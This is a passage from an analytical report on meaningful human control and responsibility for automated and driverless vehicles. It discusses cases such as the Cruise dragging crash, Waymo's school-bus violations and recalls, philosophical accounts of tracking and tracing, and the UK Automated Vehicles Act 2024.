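Drivers can also be responsible without feeling responsible. Suryana cites research in which the sense of agency, psychologists' term for the experience of causing one's own actions, weakens as automation increases. In that research, people who feel that they did not cause something are also less ready to accept responsibility for it. Although their instructions had not changed, some participants in the simulator felt less responsible on quiet stretches or when the wheel turned by itself, and others when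 it forced them into a move.

Participants who distrusted the car felt more responsible. In one of the propositions accompanying the dissertation, Suryana claims that the only way to keep an operator feeling responsible is to make sure that they "continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous". Data from 24 people in a simulator and 99 Tesla drivers are far from enough to show that this is the only way. But if the claim is even roughly true, a carmaker that wants its level 2 drivers to feel responsible has an awkward choice between building a car that seems dangerous and building one that seems safe and expecting its drivers to stop watching.

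## Driverless taxis and control without a driver

Driverless taxis run at automation level 4, so nobody on board has to watch the road while the car stays within its operational design domain. This avoids the problem of the inattentive driver. By September 2026 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had opened its taxis to the public in 14 American cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Earlier that year it was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Tesla's robotaxi operation is smaller but growing fast, from 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 to more than 1,500 in November, according to KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

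### Who decides what

The work of the missing driver falls to software, but several groups of people still influence what the car does.

| Who | What they decide | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | The destination, and whether to end the trip early | Steer, brake or choose a manoeuvre |
| Remote staff | How to answer the car's questions, and which lane or path to suggest | Step in fast enough to prevent a crash |
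| Operator | Where, when and in what weather the cars run | Correct a single manoeuvre |
| Maker | How the software perceives and reacts, and when to update it | Correct a single manoeuvre |
| Regulator | Whether the cars may run, and on which roads | Influence a particular trip |

Waymo develops the driving software and operates the taxis. In eight cities, passengers can be as young as 13 if a parent or guardian has linked their account. A 13-year-old on the way to football practice has strategic control, but nobody would expect her to understand the software or take responsibility for it.

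### What remote staff can make the car do

In *Fleet response* (2024), Waymo explains that a car in an unclear situation can send a question to a remote worker, who sees live video from its cameras and a 3D model of its surroundings. At roadworks, for example, the worker can tell the car that a lane is closed or propose a path. The software treats the answer as additional information and keeps control of the driving throughout. In Michon's terms, the worker can influence tactical choices but does not steer or brake.

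Distance and delay make it hard to give a remote operator more power. If the picture reaches her half a second late, a car travelling at 40 mph (18 metres per second) is already 9 metres further on. She also needs time to understand what she sees. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, cite research in which people sitting in an automated car took between 2 and 26 seconds to take over. At 40 mph, the car would travel between 36 and 465 metres in that time. An operator who first has to look at a screen in another city is unlikely to be quicker.

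According to the same chapter, unmanned aircraft have had about 100 times as many accidents, relative to their use, as piloted general aviation aircraft, mainly because their control systems and displays were badly designed. Driverless taxis depend less on a remote pilot, but a worker who responds to their requests for help still needs a clear view of the situation.

Suppose a taxi stops behind a school bus in low sun, and the software prompts a remote worker to check whether the bus's red lights are flashing. The worker looks at a picture full of glare and answers no. The car drives on and narrowly misses a child. Her answer changed what the car did, so she had some causal control. But she saw only what the cameras showed, and she did not decide that the car should rely on her answer. If the company blamed her alone, she would be a moral crumple zone, even though she was nowhere near the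 car.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked hard, hit her and stopped. Then it pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about 6 metres at up to roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. The driver of the first car fled.

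Cruise told NHTSA in a recall filing that its collision detection software could make a car pull over after a crash when it should stay put. The recall covered 950 cars. Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had mistaken the impact for a collision on the side of the car. One camera showed the woman's legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not identify them as part of a person or track them.

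There is normally a good reason to pull over after a crash, because a stopped car can block traffic or cause another crash. The car tracked that reason but not a much stronger one, the need to stay still while somebody might be underneath. It would have pulled over in the same way if the woman had been lying safely on the pavement. A human driver might also have hit her, but would have known it and would probably have got out to look.

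A study of shipping suggests that unmanned vehicles in general have this weakness. According to Calvert, Johnsen and George, Wróbel and colleagues reviewed 100 shipping accidents and asked what would have happened if nobody had been on board. They concluded that autonomous ships would probably run aground less often, but that groundings and fires would have worse consequences because no crew would be aboard to respond.

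Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The failure was rare only because people seldom end up under taxis. Whenever the software misread a collision in this way, it would respond wrongly, however badly somebody needed the car to stay still. This counts against saying that the car is under meaningful human control because such failures are rare, as someone who accepts a reasonable threshold for tracking might.

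Cruise's engineers had designed the cars to pull over after some collisions and could have asked what would happen if a person were underneath. Somebody was therefore in a position to understand the danger, as the weaker reading of the tracing condition requires. It is unclear whether anyone did understand it before the crash.

The company's conduct afterwards bears on the second half of the tracing condition, the awareness that others may blame you. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had dealt with the authorities. The firm found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, yet Cruise's representatives did not point it out to them. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and mistakes of judgement and did not find an intention to deceive. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors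 that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. A company that does this evidently expects blame. People who behave badly can therefore meet this half of the condition, and meeting it does not ensure that they will explain themselves to anyone.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise soon stopped its driverless service everywhere. General Motors abandoned the taxi business in December 2024 and moved the work to driver assistance for privately owned cars.

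### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until the signals end. Waymo's cars often responded correctly at first, but a defect could make them pass the bus after slowing or stopping, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In Austin, Texas, one car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

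The car therefore responded to the bus but not to the reason for waiting. It behaved as if at an ordinary stop sign, where a driver may go once the way seems clear. A school bus's signals matter because a child may step out from where no driver can see her. To track that reason, a car must stay stopped until the signals stop, even if the road looks empty.

Waymo updated the software and said that every affected car had the new version by 17 November 2025. In December it filed a recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles. The filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. But cars kept passing buses, and by late January the Austin school district had documented 23 violations, some of them after the recall, as Blad reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry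 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's statement that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date.

The update may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. For example, if there had been 10 incidents in the three months before the update and 14 in the seven months after, the monthly number would have fallen from 3.3 to 2. Waymo also says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it sounds, because the period includes the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if someone records the violation and the police act on it.

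Whether anyone at Waymo met the tracing condition depends on the date. Atlanta's schools had recorded violations since May 2025, and it is unclear when anyone at the company understood the pattern. By December, Waymo had described the defect to the regulator and taken responsibility for the remedy, so people there knew that the cars could pass stopped buses and that the company would have to answer for it. They may still have been wrong about the updated software, because understanding what the car can do now takes more than knowing about an earlier defect.

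Waymo also had a remedy that did not depend on better software. It could stop offering rides while children were travelling to and from school, as the Austin and Atlanta districts had asked. In January the Austin district was still asking. A school district does not make traffic law, and Waymo could reasonably weigh the request against its passengers' needs. But once the company had received the request and the videos, the people who decided to keep the cars on the road at those hours knew the main facts. If a car had then hit a child in front of a bus, it would have been hard to argue that nobody was responsible.

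### The case for control without a driver

Defenders of the 2018 account think that people can control a car that no one is driving. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023) give the fullest version of this argument in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*. They start from the claim that control can be indirect. An engineer who wrote part of the software, or an official who set the conditions for its use, may guide the car's behaviour if the car tracks their reasons, even though their causal link to any particular turn of the wheel is very weak.

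They can also build their reasons into roads and rules, for example with a kerb that keeps cars away from a playground. Finally, the person who understands the system and is responsible for it can be a designer, a regulator or, as Calvert, Johnsen and George suggest, an employee in a control centre. If this is right, automation and human control are compatible, and more automation can even increase control.

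Mecacci and colleagues apply the argument to mixed traffic, in which automated cars share the road with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. These road users often wrongly predict what the others will do. A pedestrian who expects every automated car to brake may step out in front of one that does not. Another pedestrian may learn that such cars always brake and block one for fun.

They take three possible solutions from the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids and find a drawback in each. Engineers could make automated cars imitate human drivers, for instance by creeping forward to signal that they are about to go. But if the cars also copied common speeding, a company would in effect change the speed limit without consulting voters. Governments could instead make people behave more predictably, with speed limiters in cars or wearable devices that buzz when a pedestrian is about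 to step out. That would reduce people's freedom, and it would be unfair to pedestrians, who never chose to share the road with these cars. The third solution is to hand difficult situations back to a driver, which brings back all the problems of inattention.

They themselves propose asking who should be in control of what at each moment. At a zebra crossing, they apply to groups of people much the same rules as in Lucy's and John's cars. Pedestrians come first, then the people in vehicles, then designers and finally the road authority. When a woman crosses lawfully, the car stops for her, even if its passenger is in a hurry. When a man stands on the crossing to annoy the traffic, his reasons conflict with the law, so the choice passes to the people in the car. They may honk, steer round him carefully or leave it to the software, but the road authority's reasons still prevent the car from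 hurting him.

This second case works less well in a driverless taxi, where the passenger cannot steer round anyone and may be 13 years old. The choice passes to the maker's software or to a remote worker.

The tracing condition also creates a problem for the proposal. Mecacci and colleagues want designers to ensure that the system never responds to the reasons of people who lack the knowledge and awareness that tracing requires. They suggest educating pedestrians for their role. But a six-year-old getting off a school bus lacks that knowledge and awareness, and the car must still stop for her. They could reply that the car stops because the legislature wants it to. That gives the right result, but it would be simpler to say that her safety is a reason for the car to stop whether or not she is one of its controllers.

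### Two attempts to state the conditions

Engineers need something more specific than tracking and tracing. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) describes four properties that a system needs. The table applies them to a driverless taxi, though the paper's example is a car with a supervising driver.

| Property | What it means | Example in a driverless taxi |
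|---|---|---|
| A moral operational design domain | People have defined where the system ought to operate as well as where it can, and it stays within those limits | The operator decides whether the taxis should run past schools at 8 am |
| Compatible representations | People and software have matching pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits | The remote worker and the software mean the same thing by "lane closed" |
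| Ability and authority that match responsibility | Nobody is responsible for more than they have the authority and ability to control | The worker who answers a question is not answerable for the camera's glare |
| Links between the system's actions and human decisions | People know their responsibility when they decide, and others can later find the decisions behind an outcome | Investigators can find who approved the rule for pulling over after a crash |

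The third property comes from work by Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who require that

$$\text{ability} \geq \text{authority} \geq \text{responsibility}.$$

A company that gives a remote worker the authority to approve a manoeuvre must therefore also give her the ability to judge it, by providing a good enough picture of the situation.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that a system that completely lacks one of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but a system that has all four may still fall short. Each property comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the situation. They also admit that their fourth property may demand more than the 2018 account did. It requires a record that connects the outcome with human decisions, whereas an engineer who understood the car but kept no notes could meet the tracing condition.

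In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) tries to make the standard usable for any autonomous system. He lists nine principles, two of which are tracking and tracing. According to the other seven, designers should distinguish people close to the machine from those further away, treat people, rules and equipment as one system, use the standard for both design and evaluation, and involve everyone with a stake. They should also make clear how humans and the machine share control, provide backups, and keep improving the system once it is in use.

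His framework has three layers. The user and any remote controller are closest to the technology. The second layer contains the designers and manufacturers, those who train the users, and the surroundings in which the machine works. Government, regulators and society form the outermost layer. The system can improve when the user or the software learns from experience, or when people further out change the software, the training or the rules. A correction involves all three layers if, for example, a parent complains that a car passed a bus, a regulator opens an inquiry and an engineer rewrites the car's code.

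A driverless taxi has no trained user, so an important role in the framework is unfilled. Calvert places the remote controller on the boundary between close and distant influence and suggests that the controller could act as a backup. But a worker who only responds to requests from the car is a poor backup when the car fails to detect its own mistake, because it will not send a request.

Calvert himself says that tracking is harder to capture in the framework than tracing, since people have to define and check the relevant reasons separately for each system. The framework is therefore most useful for identifying whom to consult. Waymo could have used it to identify the Austin school district as one of the parties to consult, but not to decide how much weight to give the district's request.

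### Is it control or just good design?

Suppose a taxi company goes bankrupt and its staff go home, but one car keeps driving for a week. It stops for every bus and obeys every sign, so it still tracks the legislature's reasons. One of the engineers understands the car perfectly and knows that others could blame her for what it does. Both conditions of the 2018 account seem to be met, although nobody can stop the car. Most people would call the car reliable or well designed, but few would say that anyone controls it.

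Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp come close to this view in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023). They argue that there are no responsibility gaps, because some harms are nobody's fault and people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. They think the real danger is what they call a control gap, which exists when a machine's causal control falls short of the guidance control it should imitate, so that the risk is higher than it morally ought to be. On this account, people are responsible for ensuring that the machine's control is good enough.

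One reply is that delegating a task can be a way of controlling it. Ezio Di Nucci defends a view of this kind in *The Control Paradox* (2020). A woman who hires a good accountant may have more control over her taxes than when she did them herself. But she can ask the accountant questions, change her instructions and dismiss him, none of which the former engineer can do with the runaway taxi.

Johannes Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) suggests another reply. He argues that a commander can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm, even without controlling how it acts once deployed, because she is in command. A taxi company likewise decides every morning whether to send out its cars. This explains why Waymo had control over the risk to Austin's schoolchildren, and why nobody controls the taxi when everyone at its company has gone home.

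Nyholm's *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) similarly stresses that people supervise such machines and can update them. Defenders of the 2018 account of meaningful human control could therefore also require that somebody be able to change or stop the system, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues already do in their third property. This seems the best answer to the objection, but it brings causal control back into the standard, because somebody must be able to change how the whole fleet behaves soon enough to matter, even if nobody can turn the wheel within half a second.

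How soon that happens can vary a great deal. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi drove onto a flooded road. The company restricted its cars' operation in bad weather the same day, and all 3,791 affected vehicles had an interim update by the end of that day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. Waymo could act so fast because it owns the cars. In the case of the school buses, about six months passed between the first violations recorded in Atlanta and the update, and violations continued after the update.

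### Can anyone understand the software?

Much of a driverless car's behaviour comes from programs that have learned from examples, so Matthias's worry about prediction applies here too. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that even the programmers may struggle to explain a decision the car makes. The tracing condition cannot be satisfied unless someone understands the car.

The usual reply is that tracing requires knowledge of what the system can do and what effects it may have. A doctor can know that a drug lowers blood pressure and is dangerous in pregnancy without knowing everything it does inside a cell. An engineer can know from tests that a car recognises cyclists well in daylight and badly in heavy rain, even if she cannot say what each number in the program does. She can then keep the car off the road in such rain.

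This answers the objection in principle, but it sets a demanding standard for testing, because the engineer has to know which situations make a difference. Cruise's tests had not prepared the company for a person under the car. Waymo believed that its update had solved the problem with school buses, but a year later NHTSA was still trying to find out why cars had passed them after the update. In both cases people could have understood the danger once they saw it, without being able to explain the whole program, but they found out too late.

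Calvert, Johnsen and George write that airlines have dealt with a similar problem partly by reporting incidents systematically and automating in small steps. They put the airlines' accident rate at 1.08 per million flights. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded the violations and the district reported them to the police, so an important part of the evidence came from outside the company. A driverless service that relies on others to discover its failures falls far short of the airlines' practice.

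### When many people share responsibility

Hundreds of people build and run a driverless taxi service, and each may know only a small part of it. Philosophers call the difficulty of finding the responsible person among them "the problem of many hands". Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a problem of "many things", because cameras, processors and programs also affect each other. The Cruise case shows that shared knowledge does not help by itself, since more than 100 employees knew about the dragging and each could assume that someone else would tell the regulators.

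Defenders can reply that the tracing condition is meant to rule out a company in which everybody knows a little and nobody accepts responsibility. The remedy is to make somebody responsible before an accident, with the authority to take the cars off the road, and to record who decided what. Laws can help by naming an operator that must answer for the service.

It is easier for a company to name a responsible person than to make sure that person understands the cars. In January 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, defended the company's record on school buses by saying that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with them every week. His speaking for the company suggests that he accepts a public role in answering for its record, but we cannot tell from it how well he or anyone else understood why some encounters went wrong. If a company appointed a safety officer without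 giving her the information and the power to stop the service, she would replace the driver as the "moral crumple zone", the person blamed for failures she had little control over.

The reply also leaves open whether one person is enough. If only one engineer understands the software, the service loses its control whenever that engineer is away, at least on the stronger reading of tracing. A sensible standard would require the organisation to always have someone on duty who understands the software, and to make sure other staff know whom to call, which the 2018 account permits but does not require.

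### Conceivable, feasible, achieved

Meaningful human control is conceivable under full automation, provided that people keep the power to change or stop the system. Responsibility does not require a person's hands to be near a steering wheel. Someone who thinks the purpose of human control is to have a person judge each situation will disagree. Jovana Davidovic, in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (2023), points out that people want such control for several purposes. For killing in war, a person's judgement in each case may matter in itself. It is much less obvious that a passenger loses anything of this kind when software decides when to brake.

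Technical feasibility is harder to judge, because it depends on how many reasons the car has to respond to. Mecacci and colleagues concede that their proposal needs machines that can tell when one person's reasons conflict with another's. They think that well-designed roads and physical barriers could do much of the work without human-level artificial intelligence. For simple reasons, present cars already respond faster than a remote worker could. On 23 January 2026 a child ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo says that its taxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before hitting her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. She had minor injuries. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so at 14 mph it would have been

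$$\left(\frac{14}{6}\right)^2 \approx 5.4$$

times as high as at 6.

The figure for the human driver comes from Waymo's own model, which starts when the child appeared. A careful driver might have slowed down earlier, after seeing the other children and the crossing guard. NHTSA is also investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools when children arrive and leave. Braking for a child in the road responds to a near reason, while driving slowly because it is 8 am outside a school responds to a more general one. Engineers have to decide in advance how much weight the car should give the general reason.

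A company's present driverless taxi service may achieve meaningful human control in some respects and not in others, since a car may track one reason well and another badly. Tesla claims that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries, but even a perfect record would not show whether the cars respond to the right reasons or whether anyone at the company understands where they fail. The evidence for Waymo is better on some roads than on others. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three of the company's driverless cars drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway on 5 November 2026. The next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic. A human driver would normally understand such a manoeuvre as an instruction to stay back, so the car failed at coordination as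 well as tracking.

The DMV said similar incidents had occurred in May. It called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them until the company showed it had corrected the problem. Nobody had been hurt. The ban is an example of control from a distance, since officials who could not have steered any of the cars took them all off the state's freeways. The ban came about six months after the first incidents the DMV mentioned. Waymo suspended paid freeway rides in every city that had them, but it continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

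## The British Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* assigns much of the responsibility in advance, whereas the authorities in Tempe and Key Largo dealt with it only after somebody had died. Once the Act is fully in force, a car may drive itself on British roads only if a named party is responsible for how it drives.

The Act defines "control" as control of a vehicle's motion, which is a narrow form of causal control. A vehicle "travels autonomously" if its own equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. Level 2 cars therefore do not travel autonomously. The Williston driver had to watch the road, so under the Act he would have kept all of a driver's liabilities.

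The transport secretary may authorise a car that can travel autonomously, safely and legally in specified places and circumstances, which resemble an operational design domain. The authorisation must state whether each self-driving feature needs a person in the car who can take over.

### Three roles

| Role | Who holds it | Main duties | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Usually a company, such as the maker | Ensure that the car continues to drive safely and legally | No penalty for a traffic infraction that the operator wholly caused |
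| User-in-charge | The person who could take control of a car that is driving itself | Be fit and qualified to drive, and take over when the car prompts her | No prosecution for the way the car drives |
| Licensed operator | Usually a company running a service with no user-in-charge | Detect and deal with problems during the journey | No general immunity |

A car commits a traffic infraction if it does something that would be an offence if a person were in control and nothing could be proved about their state of mind. Running a red light would be an infraction even if nobody was to blame. The transport secretary can then order the self-driving entity to prevent similar infractions, make it compensate other road users, fine it, or suspend the car's authorisation.

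The Act's criminal penalties for companies and their staff are mainly for giving the government false information relevant to safety or failing to provide information it has required. These offences carry up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing facts would have revealed a higher risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. The offences cover conduct like Cruise's false report after the San Francisco crash.

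### One journey through the Act

A woman is reading in the driver's seat while her car drives itself along a motorway. The car is doing 60 mph where roadworks have lowered the limit to 50. The authorisation does not cover heavy rain, and a storm is ahead, so the car issues a "transition demand", a signal that she must take control by the end of a set period. Suppose that the period is ten seconds, in which the car travels about 270 metres. The rules in the UK Parliament's *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the second part of the Act, give these results:

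| When | What happens | Does she have immunity? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the demand | A camera records the car at 60 mph | Yes |
| During the ten seconds, before she takes over | Another camera records it at 60 mph | Yes, because the car must still drive safely and legally |
| During the ten seconds, just after she takes over | A camera records the car before she has had time to slow down | Yes, if she is driving as a careful and competent driver would |
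| After the ten seconds, while she is still reading | The car stops safely in its lane, as designed, although stopping on a motorway is an offence | No |
| After the ten seconds, while she is still reading | The car fails to deal safely with her inaction and hits another vehicle | Yes, for what results from that failure |

Responsibility for the driving therefore passes to her when she takes over or when the period ends, whichever comes first. The Act treats a user-in-charge as the driver, but it does not attribute the car's behaviour to her if she did not cause it. Even after she loses her immunity, a prosecutor would still have to show that she committed an offence, perhaps by failing to act.

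The Act requires regulations that make the transition period long enough for the user-in-charge to prepare and take control, but it does not fix the length itself. The slowest people in the takeover research needed 26 seconds, in which this car would travel about 700 metres. If the regulations required 20 seconds and the car gave only 10, the transition demand would not meet the requirements, and the user-in-charge would keep her immunity.

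To rely on her immunity, she must also prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that the transition period had not ended. The best evidence is probably the car's record, which a company may hold. If she instead claims that the car failed to deal safely with her inaction, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt.

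The user-in-charge can lose her immunity through her own conduct. If she climbs into the back seat, she is no longer in a position to take control, so she loses immunity for what the car does from then on but keeps a driver's duties. She also loses immunity if she tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to. It is an offence for her to use the car if a competent and careful person would have seen, when she switched the system on, that the car was in a dangerous state.

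If the same car were a taxi with nobody in a position to drive, the licensed operator would have to deal with the problem. Using a car in this way is a crime unless it has both an authorised feature and a licensed operator, and is punishable by up to life imprisonment if the car kills someone.

The Act creates no driving offence for the self-driving entity. If a car kills somebody even though the company was careful and honest, it may face orders and fines, but possibly nobody has committed a crime. The Act therefore leaves open the culpability gap described at the start of the report. That seems better than convicting the woman for something she could not have prevented.

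### What is in force in late 2026

Most of these rules are not yet in force, and nobody in Britain holds any of the three roles. The Department for Transport expects the remaining provisions to take effect in late 2027 (*Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme*, 2026). The transport secretary cannot authorise any car until a statement of safety principles takes effect. The department published a draft of the statement in June 2026. In October the technology trade association techUK noted in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the department still had to analyse responses to the draft and Parliament had to approve the final text. techUK expected a further consultation on the wider rules around the turn of the year.

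One part of the Act, the permitting scheme for automated passenger services, already applies. The minister Simon Lightwood announced the regulations on 23 April 2026 (Lightwood, 2026, *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*), and companies have been able to apply for permits since 15 May (Department for Transport, 2026). A pilot can run without a safety driver if it has a permit and the necessary vehicle approvals. The department's guidance limits remote staff to advising the software. Operators must keep up-to-date training documents, and companies must give a first notice of a serious event within 24 hours of learning about it.

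Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first paid service on 3 September, with a licensed driver in every car. The cars run under the older rules for private hire vehicles rather than the new permits, so the driver must be ready to intervene and is legally responsible throughout the journey (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). At that time, no operator in London had completed the first stage of the permit process. The city's transport authority had approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial (London Assembly, 2026, *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London*).

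These drivers have much the same task as Rafaela Vasquez had in Tempe. Their presence may also make it harder for an injured person to claim compensation. Under a 2018 law, an insurer must pay when a car causes an accident while driving itself, even if nobody was negligent. The law firm Anthony Gold argues in *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) that a car somebody has to monitor probably does not count as driving itself. The victim might then have to prove that the driver or a company was at fault.

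### Whose reasons does the safety standard express?

The Act requires the safety principles to aim to make cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten principles based on how such drivers behave. Cars should, for example, obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, take extra care around people at risk and stay within the limits of their design.

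Requiring a car to match a careful driver works fairly well as a tracking requirement. A careful driver slows down outside a school because a child may run out, so the car must respond to that possibility too. The department also rejected numerical targets, such as a percentage reduction in collisions, because small pilots would not produce enough data to test them. Another reason to judge behaviour rather than averages is that averages can hide a failure of tracking. The department cites research by Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles, yet Waymo's cars also drove past stopped school buses.

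The draft still relies partly on averages. The department expects cars that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as such drivers "collectively". A fleet with Cruise's rare defect could be very safe on average, yet one of its cars could still drag a person along the road, which a careful driver who knew she had hit someone would not do. The Act requires cars to be "acceptably safe", and the transport secretary must judge what that means. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven left open who should set such a threshold.

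The standard mostly reflects the public's reasons, as Parliament and the government interpret them. The government must consult bodies representing industry, road users and road safety, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement. The standard covers the passenger's safety, but none of the principles covers her wish to arrive on time, and the department leaves her wellbeing to other rules. The standard therefore gives most weight to reasons that are distant on the proximity scale.

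It does not rank those reasons against each other. Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist doing 12 mph on a road with a solid white centre line. The Highway Code lets a driver cross the line to overtake a cyclist only if she is doing 10 mph or less and the road is clear, so the first principle keeps the car behind her. The seventh requires the car to be considerate towards her. It can satisfy both by hanging back, but other conflicts will be harder to avoid. techUK wants the government to apply the principles flexibly and in context, which would leave much of the ranking to officials.

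The department also left out explainability, which it thinks other rules should cover. The 2018 account requires that people can demonstrate and verify a system's responsiveness. Good tests may be enough for that, but the injured man from the start of the report wants to know why the car mistook the shoulder for the road, and tests would not be enough to tell him.

### Can a law create tracing?

A legal duty does not give anyone the understanding that the tracing condition requires. The British Act requires the self-driving entity to be "capable of competently discharging" its duties, which should exclude some unsuitable companies. But a company, unlike an individual, may appear competent because one employee understands the software and another accepts responsibility for it. Under the 2018 account, this arrangement is a gap.

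The Act comes closest to making an individual responsible in its rules on information. The government may require a company to nominate someone, with her consent, to be responsible for the information it provides. If the company commits an information offence, she commits it too, unless she proves that she took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. She must therefore know that others may blame her for false or missing information, which is narrower than knowing that they may blame her for what the car does. The Act does not require her to understand the software, so the company could nominate a lawyer who knows little about it.

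Germany gives an individual a more direct role in the car's operation. Under its Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, every driverless vehicle needs a "technical supervisor", who must be a natural person and can switch off the automation remotely. If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it stops safely and proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. A 2022 ordinance required the supervisor to have an engineering or technical qualification and training from the manufacturer.

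She is a better candidate for tracing than a British company, because one person has relevant knowledge, a recognised duty and the power to stop the car. But she would not know from an engineering degree that a particular car may mistake a person underneath it for a collision on its side. She also does not have to watch the car continuously, so she may not learn of a fault that the car fails to detect. If a court blamed her for such a fault, she would be in the moral crumple zone.

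Legal roles can still lead people to gain the understanding they lack. A nominated person who needs to prove due diligence has good reason to ask the engineers where the car fails and to record their answers. The government will be able to summon and question anyone who has done paid work for the company, and prosecutors will mostly be unable to use the answers against that person. An engineer with doubts would therefore have less to fear from speaking, which could matter in a case like Cruise's.

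The Act also lets the government gather evidence from outside the company by requiring police forces and local councils to report incidents, so it would depend less on volunteers such as the Austin school district. A single traffic infraction is grounds for suspending a car's authorisation.

Marketing rules may help drivers understand what a car cannot do. From 7 January 2027, companies may use words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" to promote a vehicle only if the government has authorised the vehicle, according to Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026). The list of restricted words does not include "Autopilot", the name that Christopher Hart criticised after the Williston crash, but the government can add to it.

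On the weaker reading of the tracing condition, a law can largely satisfy it by giving someone access to the facts and notice that she is liable. The stronger reading requires an understanding that a law can only make more likely.

Even a nominated person who understands the car may be unable to take unsafe cars off the road, because the Act does not require the company to let her do so. Senior managers may have that power, but they share the company's guilt for an information offence only if they consented to it or connived in it. The government has yet to write the detailed rules, and the Act seems to allow a rule requiring companies to give someone who understands the cars the authority to stop them.
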